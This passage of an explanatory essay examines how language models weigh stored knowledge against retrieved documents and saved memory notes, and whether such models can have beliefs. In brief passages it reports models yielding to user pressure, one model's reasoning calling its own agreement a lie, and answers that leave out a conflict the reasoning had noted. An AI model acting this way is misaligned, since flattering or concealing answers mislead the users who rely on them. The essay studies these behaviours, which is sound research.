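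A 2024 study that Augenstein describes suggests the opposite about uniqueness. Models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. A fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance to persuasion better than its popularity did. The samples may explain the disagreement, since the film questions concern stable facts, and the number of edits to a whole entry is weak evidence about any one fact in it.

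If the 2024 result holds for current models, retrieval will be least effective for the facts that most need updating, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, because models will be least likely to accept new text about them. A person who knows that a city's name has changed twice should, by contrast, give extra weight to a recent report about it.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that first misstate a country's capital and then ask for it. Larger models tended to answer more often with the capital learned in training. In 17 models, this answer was also more common for countries that people write about more, but the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those models may have trained on so much text that they learned even obscure capitals well, or the researchers' estimate of how often each country appears may not match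 the models' training data.

### Plausibility and the number of sources

Models are less likely to follow absurd documents than plausible ones. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a word, so that the passage no longer made sense, their model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Llama 4 rejected some similarly far-fetched sentences, such as one naming an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

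In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied subtler errors. They kept only questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models could reliably answer, then had a language model write a document supporting the most tempting wrong option. Most of the models' answers followed the document. The models resisted most often on an older test set of openly counterfactual claims, and least often on the psychology questions.

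The number of passages on each side has a large effect as well. Xie and colleagues varied it, with these results for how often a model kept its stored answer:

| Passages for and against the stored answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
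| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe the models' preference for passages that agree with them as confirmation bias. The label seems too harsh for the balanced cases, because someone with good reason to believe a claim should still believe it after seeing equal evidence for and against it.

### Task, wording and language

The kind of task also affects which source a model uses. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave three small Llama 3 models false statements about world capitals and Olympic champions, and false warnings that a programming function was out of date. The models mostly gave the stored answer for capitals and the answer in the prompt for Olympic champions. In programming, they mostly kept using the function despite instructions in the prompt not to.

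Wording can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a capital the same and changed only the form of the question, for example from a plain question to a sentence for the model to complete, beginning "Of course". This changed how often a model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's summary gives 80). A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital made all 31 models more likely to accept it, as Xie and colleagues' results would predict. But unrelated text about plant cells raised acceptance from 29% to 93% in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, and lowered it in some newer models.

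The language of a question affects whether a model has an answer of its own for a retrieved passage to contradict. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two question sets translated into ten languages. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 52.7% of the questions about people, places and works in English but only 27.6% in Chinese. When a model had the right answer and was given a passage in the same language that contradicted it, the model kept its answer 13.4% of the time on average, and 28.4% of the time on questions that required reasoning.

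When the passage and the question were in different languages, passages in languages with plenty of training text were the most persuasive on reasoning questions. On questions about people, places and works, how close the passage's language was to the question's mattered more. A system that retrieves a Kazakh decree and an English travel guide might therefore favour one because of its language rather than its accuracy.

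### Heads that serve memory and context

The answer depends on which name gets the higher score inside the network. Some attention heads copy a name from the passage, while others raise the score of the name the weights associate with the subject, as in the Colosseum example. In 2024 Jin and colleagues called these context heads and memory heads, and changed models' answers by disabling some of them. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the two answers' scores layer by layer and found that neither was clearly higher until the second half of the network.

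Later work casts doubt on the fixed division of labour that the labels suggest. As Fouilhé and colleagues report, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a head can switch between supporting answers from memory and answers from context when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. The effect of altering several heads together also isn't just the sum of their separate effects. Turning off a "memory head" is therefore not a dependable way to make a model rely on retrieved documents.

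A general signal for which source a model is using has also been hard to find. Bae and colleagues trained probes to detect the source, and these worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. Probes trained on factual questions mostly scored near chance (50%) on programming, although accuracy peaked at 80.65% in a few layers of the largest model.

### Whether the model weighs evidence

A contest between scores may sound unlike weighing evidence, but the arithmetic can be the same. Let A be the hypothesis that the capital is called Astana, N the hypothesis that it is called Nur-Sultan, and D a retrieved document that gives the name as Astana. Bayes' rule can be written as a sum:

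log [P(A | D) / P(N | D)] = log [P(A) / P(N)] + log [P(D | A) / P(D | N)]

Suppose the weights favour Nur-Sultan by 4 to 1, and such a document is nine times as likely to exist if the name is Astana. The log-odds for Astana are then −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81, which is a probability of about 0.69. A network would produce the same probability if memory raised Nur-Sultan's score by 1.39 and the document raised Astana's by 2.20. It would be weighing evidence if the size of the document's effect depended on how good the document is as evidence.

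Some of the results fit this. Well-known facts are harder to overturn, absurd documents are less persuasive, and adding passages on one side makes that side more persuasive. Augenstein also reports that models made more use of documents published after the claim they were checking, and of fact-checkers' pages. But she suggests that the fact-checkers' direct, assertive style may be the reason, and style is a poor guide to reliability.

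Other results don't fit. Given the same two passages, Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. The order hardly affected GPT-4. When Xie and colleagues split one side's evidence into separate facts without removing any, ChatGPT switched to the other side's answer in 38.2% of cases. The order of passages and the way evidence is split are not evidence for either answer, just as the form of a question or a paragraph about plant cells is not evidence about a capital city.

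Models may also defer to a lone document at high rates because a passage followed by a question looks like a reading test, where the right answer is whatever the passage says. A student can give that answer without believing it, so the deference may have little to do with evidence. An instruction can easily reverse the models' choices, which supports this explanation, since telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge adds no evidence about who directed a film.

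Luo and colleagues came closer to separating the two by checking whether models mention the conflict. Only about a third of answers mentioned it, and in every model, doing so was associated with keeping the stored answer. Usually a model adopted the document's claim without comment. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so some answers left out a conflict that the reasoning had noted. People also weigh evidence without saying so, which means that an answer that omits the conflict doesn't by itself show whether the model weighed the evidence.

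A more direct test would vary the quality of the evidence and hold everything else fixed. Researchers could give a model the track records of two invented news agencies, one right nine times out of ten and the other right half the time, and then have each contradict the same stored fact in the same words. The reliable agency's report should change the probability the model assigns to that fact by roughly the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, and the other agency's report should hardly change it. Ten copies of one report should count for little more than a single copy, while ten independent reports should count for much more. The model should favor a newer report on the name of a capital, which can change, but not on the date of a past battle. These results should hold regardless of the order of the passages or the wording of the question, and the model should use the resulting answer in a later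 task that doesn't refer to the documents.

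## Tools, written memory and beliefs held outside the model

Many current assistants let the model start searches and save text for later conversations. A claim can then pass from a web page into the context and then into a saved file without changing the weights. Since 1998, philosophers have argued over whether a written record of this kind can be one of its user's beliefs.

### The tool loop

A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request that other software carries out. The process is a loop:

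1. The software puts the user's message and a description of each tool in the context.
2. The model generates either an answer or a request, such as the name of a search tool and a query.
3. If the model has generated a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer context. It may request another tool, and the loop ends when it produces an answer instead.

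According to Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool*, Claude can send a request to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's application then performs the operation.

Suppose a user asks a model for the name of Kazakhstan's capital. The model's training text ends in early 2022. The model requests a search, the software returns a report on the September 2022 decree that renamed the capital, and the model answers "Astana" and saves a note. A week later, the user asks again in a new conversation.

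| Stage | Name the weights favour | Name in the context | Name in the memory file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks | Nur-Sultan | None | None |
| The search result arrives | Nur-Sultan | Astana | None |
| The model saves a note | Nur-Sultan | Astana | Astana |
| The conversation ends | Nur-Sultan | No context | Astana |
| The user asks again | Nur-Sultan | None | Astana |
| The software returns the note | Nur-Sultan | Astana | Astana |

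If the model neither opens the file containing the right name nor searches again, it will probably answer "Nur-Sultan". Conversely, a system that saved "Nur-Sultan" in a note in 2021 could keep giving that outdated name after its developer installed a newer model whose weights favour "Astana".

A claim can also drop out of the context during a single task. Anthropic offers software that clears old tool results when the context is nearly full but leaves memory files unchanged. By the end of a long task, a note in those files may be all that remains of a search, and it won't include the source's date or publisher unless the model copied them.

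### How current systems keep notes

Developers give models memory by combining short notes, running summaries and searchable logs of past conversations. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relies mainly on notes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts with an empty context, and only the user's written instructions and Claude's notes about the user's corrections and preferences carry over. For models using the memory tool, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. Anthropic advises developers to delete files that nothing has accessed for a long time, but this does not remove a false note that the model reads regularly.

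ChatGPT uses all three designs. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes separate saved memories and a broader summary that the software continually updates. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it doesn't search the user's history for every response. The same claim can therefore be stored in several places. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who removes "Nur-Sultan" from one place may leave it in another.

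OpenAI has tried to deal with outdated entries through a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* quotes the company as saying this offset the staleness of saved memories. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

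Repeatedly rewriting a summary can damage it, because each version builds on the previous one, not the original conversations. In one experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent scored 43.2% when it rewrote its notes in place, 50.0% when it could only add to them, and 76.6% when it worked from the raw records. Those notes held lessons about solving problems, so the figures may not apply to notes about facts.

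### Missed updates

To find out where memory systems go wrong, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, wrote long conversations for 20 invented users whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years. They checked each system's entries after every session that should have changed them. These are the results for the shorter of two sets of conversations:

| System | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
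|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

The systems rarely wrote a wrong update. Far more often they made no update, in many cases because they had never stored the original fact. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, and this is a reason for some caution about MemOS's lead.

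Other changes are harder to catch because nobody announces them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The systems were asked whether the user still cycles, given a request that assumes the user does (for a bicycle maintenance plan, say), and given a neutral request for help with the week's commute. When the change was indirect, as it is here, the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 69% of the time on the direct question, 14% on the request that assumed the old fact, and 55% on the neutral request. It could often tell that a memory was out of date when asked, but it usually went along with a user who took the old fact for granted.

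Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best existing memory system they tested. On the direct questions, its search returned the new information 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the old entry it affected, but marked only 3.3% of these entries for updating. The researchers then built a prototype that decides which old entries still hold as soon as new information arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the score was only 43% on neutral requests after an indirect change.

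### Old and new entries side by side

A system that never deletes anything will eventually hold several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) describes such a store, built from 892 real facts that had changed, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. On questions about the current value, a similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Old and new statements both name Sagan, so the search has little basis for telling them apart.

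Sorting the top results by date put a current statement first 92.5% of the time, but this didn't reliably help the model reading them. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

In a more controlled comparison, Murshed set up two stores that returned the same top statement for every question. One had overwritten the older versions, and the other still returned them further down the list. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the first store and 32.7% with the second, while GLM answered 97.9% and 68.4%. When Murshed added the year to each statement, the models could resolve the contradiction, and the gap disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM.

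Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found a similar effect with only four statements in the context. Replacing one irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the answer cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for a small Qwen model and to 87.8% for a larger one, even though the prompt included the rule that later statements replace earlier ones. However, the updates were invented (one replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models may also have favoured the old answer because they had learned it in training.

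Overwriting old entries works only if the software can detect that two statements concern the same fact. One common method, which compares embeddings, put the current version first 85.9% of the time when every statement gave the person's full name, but 51.3% of the time when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Some products also identify outdated statements but don't use that information when searching. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, the software at the core of Zep, marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put a current statement first only 34.7% of the time. When the search used the marks, this rose to 83.3%.

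A memory store could record the capital of Kazakhstan as "Astana" in 2018, "Nur-Sultan" in 2019 and "Astana" again in 2022. Murshed counts a restored value as current whichever note it comes from, so a system can be marked correct even if it retrieved the 2018 note.

### A saved note against a fresh lookup

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested what happens when a note conflicts with a current source, such as when a note puts a meeting in Room A but the calendar puts it in Room B. Four small Qwen3 models received both as fixed text, without a live tool. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, never followed a plain outdated note, but always followed one that the researchers had made look as current as they could. Dating the note just one day later than the calendar entry was enough to make the model follow it much more often.

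Preferring the later date is usually sensible, but the date on a note may only show when someone wrote it. If an agent copies "Nur-Sultan" from a 2020 travel guide into a note today, the note will have today's date. To rank the note properly against a 2022 report, a model would also need the guide's date.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the same exhibition, he looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street.

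Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same part in explaining what he does as Inga's memory does. The belief in question is dispositional, like Kai's belief about snails. They point to four features of Otto's case:

1. Otto uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it.
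2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were less sure that belief requires past endorsement, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory.

### Applying the conditions to AI systems

| Condition | Memory file | Retrieval index | Live web search |
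|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, if every conversation starts with it | Only if a search runs each time | Only when the model requests it |
| Easy availability | Yes | If the query finds the passage | Varies with the site and search engine |
| Endorsement on reading | Often | Often, for a lone passage | Less clear when results disagree |
| Past endorsement | Sometimes | By whoever chose the documents, if anyone | No |

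Anthropic instructs the model to check its memory directory first, which is fairly close to Otto's habit of consulting his notebook. Web search is less similar, because a model whose weights strongly favour "Nur-Sultan" may give that answer without searching.

Evidence on endorsement is mixed. Hu and Ramachandran's models acted on the outdated value 92% to 100% of the time, but in those tasks the note was their only source. The larger models refused to follow a plain note when it conflicted with the calendar, but this doesn't count against endorsement, since Otto would also doubt an entry if he saw a sign that the museum had moved. The effect of instructions is stronger evidence against endorsement. GPT-5.5 largely stopped following documents when told to use its own knowledge, whereas Otto wouldn't stop trusting his notebook just because someone told him to. A model that uses a text only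 for the task at hand may be accepting it without believing it.

Many saved notes record claims that nobody had endorsed as fact. Chen and colleagues tested memory systems on conversations in which the assistant mentioned false details that the user never confirmed. MemOS kept only 44.9% of these details out of its memory. Memobase kept out 80.8%, but it stored little of anything. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how saving a remark can also turn hearsay into settled fact, after which agents follow the confident wording regardless of the source. For example, a user's "I think they changed it back to Nur-Sultan" could become "The capital is Nur-Sultan". *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) treats the loss of such a qualification as an error even if the claim is true.

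Live search does not meet this condition at all. If it counted as belief anyway, anyone who edited an encyclopedia page would change the beliefs of every system that relies on that page, including systems not running at the time.

### Objections to the extended mind

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected since 2001 that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but the pencil doesn't think. Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either. He asks instead whether the notebook is part of a larger system that thinks.

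The contrast between brain and paper is less clear in an AI system, because a model's weights are also a file and do nothing until a computer loads them. The weights still differ from a note in that they shape every answer, while a note affects only the conversations in which software puts it in the context.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on what they mean, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Clark replied by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of written text. He argued that we would count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though the text's meaning depends on convention. The objection is weaker for a language model, because philosophers also disagree about whether anything in the network has meaning of its own.

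Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that it is simpler to say Otto believes that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he reads the address there. Clark and Chalmers had already considered this description and thought it added a needless step, just as it would to say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Rupert answered that human memory has features notebooks lack, such as old associations interfering with learning new ones.

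AI systems show something like this interference, since Murshed's models did much worse when older versions stayed in the results. But adding the years nearly removed the effect, so the models seem more like readers with two undated documents than people with muddled memories. In another sign that models treat notes as ordinary text, Hu and Ramachandran found that labelling outdated text as notes made models 23 to 39 percentage points less likely to follow it. This caution was appropriate in the test, but Otto trusts his notebook without such caution.

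Rupert's account fits the model well, because nothing in the model favours "Astana" before the note arrives. But the system made up of the model, the software and the file was disposed to answer "Astana" all week. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that outside processes can be part of a mind from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Both claims start from a person who already has a mind, such as Otto, who wants to see the exhibition and trusts his notebook. The argument therefore shows at most that if an AI system believes anything, its notes could be among its beliefs.

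### Whether the system can be steadier than the model

A simple calculation shows how a note can steady a system's answers. Let f be the chance that the note reaches the context, u the chance that the model follows it, and p the chance that the model answers "Astana" without it. If the note gives the name as Astana, then

P(Astana) = fu + (1 − f)p

Suppose the model alone gives each name half the time, so p = 0.5. With f = 0.9 and u = 0.98, the system answers "Astana" 0.882 + 0.05 ≈ 93% of the time. If the note wrongly gives the name as Nur-Sultan, the system answers "Nur-Sultan" 93% of the time, so it is just as consistent but usually wrong.

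The gain also depends on how the note gets into the context. If the system has to search for the note, rewording the question can lower f, and the answer again varies with the wording. Loading the file in every conversation avoids this.

A file can also preserve a mistake that would otherwise have disappeared. If a model wrongly concedes a point to a persistent user, the concession doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the model has saved it as a note. A system with saved notes can therefore easily keep a claim for longer than its model alone would, but it has more difficulty dropping the claim when there is good reason to. The memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. Many of these tests used small or older models, so the leading systems of late 2026 may do better.

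### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A system that checks an official source every time has no stored note that can go out of date. This is probably the best policy for a capital whose name has changed twice since 2019. People do the same with train times, checking them before each journey instead of memorizing them.

A system can't look everything up, though, because a lookup relies on information it already has. To prefer a report from 2022 to one from 2019, a model must already treat the later report as replacing the earlier one. If it had to look up that rule too, it would need some way to judge the new results.

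A system also needs some cue to look things up. If a user with an injured leg asks for a commuting plan without mentioning the injury, a system that searches only for what the request mentions may recommend cycling. A person who knew about the injury would take it into account without being asked. Loading a short file of such facts into every conversation could partly make up for this, and a date beside each fact would show the model which ones to check again.

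## Theories of belief applied to language models

Otto's notebook can hold one of his beliefs only because Otto already has beliefs. Whether a language model has beliefs depends on the theory of belief as well as on the experiments, because the same change in a model's answer can count against belief under one theory but not under another.

### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from what most theories of belief have in common. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

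1. Nearly every theory explains belief through internal representations, dispositions to act, or some combination of the two.
2. Language models have internal states that represent the world.
3. It is unclear whether they have robust dispositions to act.
4. So it remains open whether they have beliefs.

Most of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence concerns the second premise. They argue that models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for a representation: it must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and come from a process of selection. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares held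 a black piece, a white piece or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed too.

Another experiment tested for structure by giving GPT-3, which had only processed text, examples that matched names for shades of red with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then match names and codes for shades of blue, which suggests that it represented how the colours relate to one another. Training also involves selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

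Some of the evidence is less favourable. Some researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that their conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small extent.

The evidence on action is harder to judge. Coding agents break a goal into steps, test their work and change their plans when a test fails, which is natural to describe in terms of beliefs about the code. But users set the goals, the agent's tendencies depend heavily on the prompt, and each session starts without any memory of the last. (Saved notes make this last point weaker than it was.)

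Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One reply they suggest is that each session produces a separate agent. Another is that a model has stable beliefs but doesn't always express them, because it also has a stable goal such as pleasing the user. This second reply fits many of the conversations in which models gave way to pressure, including the one where DeepSeek's reasoning described its agreement as a lie. It doesn't explain why neutral changes in wording affect answers. When a model gives one answer to "Homeland premiered on" and another to "Homeland originally aired on", the difference does nothing to please the user.

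### Grounding and next-word prediction

Some critics deny that models represent the world, which would rule out their having beliefs about it. One argument is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Bender and Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When one islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a catapult is, because it has never encountered anything on land.

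Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A thing also needn't cause its representation. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm, even though a fall in air pressure causes both. The octopus might also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus could represent the catapult, but they point out that many current models process images as well as text. Most people who know the name of Kazakhstan's capital also learned it only from words and maps.

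The other objection is that training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so the model is a "stochastic parrot" that reproduces patterns of words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can represent the world as a way of predicting text. Representing some physics helps it predict the next word of a physics textbook, and it will predict old news reports better if it represents when Kazakhstan's capital changed its name.

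This is a good reply to the claim that models represent nothing. But a model that predicts reports from 2018, 2020 and 2023 needs to represent which name writers used in each year. Unlike a believer, it doesn't obviously need to treat one name as the right one now.

### Belief as a matter of surface facts

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief depends entirely on readily observed facts, not on deep facts about a brain or a network. He counts behaviour, conscious experience and habits of inference as surface facts, so part of believing that there is beer in the fridge is a tendency to feel surprised on finding none.

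Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns why people care about belief. Suppose Trina and Jordan both act, feel and reason like people who find plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's inner workings are completely different. If we said that only Trina "believes" they are hideous and invented another word for Jordan's state, we would soon need a third word for what the two have in common. The third word would be the useful one, because we could use it to predict how either of them would act, feel and reason. Schwitzgebel concludes that "belief" means, or should mean, what they have in common.

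He thinks that a system without any conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Since he expects no early agreement about whether AI systems are conscious, he defines a second notion, belief*, that leaves experience out. A language model believes* that P if it meets these conditions well enough:

1. It consistently gives P, or something equivalent, when asked directly.
2. It often brings P into answers on other subjects where P is relevant.
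3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know it or denies its obvious consequences.
4. It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from P when they matter.
5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

These conditions are close to what the experiments measured. A model that says "Astana" on seven wordings and "Nur-Sultan" on three has trouble with the first condition, and one that gives up 2 + 2 = 4 because a user insists has trouble with the fifth. The edit that gave Grace Stone Coates a new university but left her old occupation in place fails the fourth. False claims that researchers implant with thousands of documents meet the conditions much better. Schwitzgebel thinks a belief can have any causal history, or none, so it doesn't matter that these claims were implanted.

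In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then gave reasoning that led to cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time didn't generally have beliefs* on such matters, though they were very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models may well have beliefs* about more subjects. He draws no sharp boundary and recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is accurate enough for the purpose.

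Interpretationists also start from behaviour. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein describes a version of interpretationism that he defends with the philosopher Harvey Lederman. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which are real because the best geological theory needs them to explain the data. On this view, a system has beliefs if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. So a system could really have beliefs without structured internal representations.

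DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. How serious this objection is depends on how strictly one takes the word "best" in the claim that a system has the beliefs that the best theory of its behavior attributes to it. If a list of wordings predicts a model's answers better than a belief about Kazakhstan does, the belief isn't part of the best theory, so on this view the model doesn't have it.

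### Quasi-belief and the charge that it is too cheap

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists would call this belief. Chalmers leaves open whether it is, so that people can discuss what a model will do without first settling whether it has a mind. For example, a programmer can ask whether an agent quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, because the answer affects which commands the agent will use.

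Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the standard for attributing quasi-states such as quasi-desires is too low. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon thinks the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model is more than a matter of degree, and that philosophers must eventually determine whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

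Chalmers accepts that a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is too inconsistent, though he thinks current models are consistent enough to have many. A strict interpreter could also deny that ELIZA has quasi-beliefs, because a few simple rules predict everything it does and talk of desires adds nothing. This argument doesn't exclude a coding agent, because no such short list of rules predicts what it will do next.

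Congdon is right that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether models have real beliefs, which is its purpose. But it is easy to misuse the term by saying that models have "only" quasi-beliefs. This denies that they have real beliefs, and the definition doesn't support that.

### Truth as a standard of correctness

Even a state that represents the world and guides behaviour may not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set out an argument that no state of a pre-trained model is one:

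1. A belief is defective if it is false, but other representations, such as imaginings, are not.
2. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states only to predict its training text.
3. These states are therefore defective if they predict the text badly, but not simply because they are false.
4. So none of them is a belief.

The argument applies even if the network contains an accurate model of the world. Accuracy would only be a means of predicting text, and a simpler, false model that predicted the text better would fulfill its function.

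Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to every language model. Post-training can reward truthful answers, which may give the model's internal states the further goal of being true. Connecting a model to its surroundings through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true. The evidence on sycophancy makes this worry more serious, because if raters also reward agreement, a state that helps the model agree with a mistaken user serves part of the purpose that training gave it.

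The argument depends on its third premise. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training to predict text can select for states that track the world, and that this can be enough to give those states the function of representing it. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that states can have this function without being subject to a standard of truth. But evolution didn't select human brains for accuracy either, so anyone who thinks that human beliefs aim at truth has to explain why a network's states couldn't come to aim at it in a similar way.

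Camila Hernandez Flowerman reaches a stronger conclusion. She distinguishes philosophers who deny that belief has any norm, those who accept one only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and those who accept one in a stronger sense. She argues that if either of the last two groups is right, language models are incapable of belief, given their structure. Hofweber and colleagues also accept a norm, but they think the right training can make a model subject to it.

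Experiments on accuracy can't easily settle this disagreement. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which the standards of rationality don't apply. A model that contradicts itself might be irrational, falling short of a standard of consistency, or arational, faithfully reproducing the contradictions in its training text.

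### Coherence and a definition of credence

If a model does aim at truth, its beliefs should be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. To extend this requirement to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence based on the question "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all assenting replies, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for dissenting replies. Suppose a model gives assenting replies a probability of 0.56, dissenting replies 0.14 and evasive replies 0.30. Its credence in p is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8, because the formula excludes evasive replies.

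Nothing in this definition forces a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they should, using a proof that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The model that lost money on both bets earlier had a credence of 0.8 that Astana is the capital and 0.4 that it isn't. Lowering each by 0.1 makes them coherent:

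| Credences | Score if Astana is the capital | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

A lower score is better, so the coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce showed that every incoherent set of credences can be improved in this way. This gives a model a reason to be coherent only if the model aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues don't apply the coherence requirement to models that have only been pre-trained.

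The evidence on wording is a problem for the definition, which gives a number for one form of a question when a model might give a different number for another form with the same meaning. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the definition to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong credence for a model that agrees to please a user while its reasoning states the opposite.

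### Whether models can revise their beliefs

The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that a state is a belief only if the person who has it can revise it in response to evidence. She reasoned that anyone who has a belief ought to revise it when faced with strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. Her argument seems to count against language models having beliefs, because their weights stay fixed after training.

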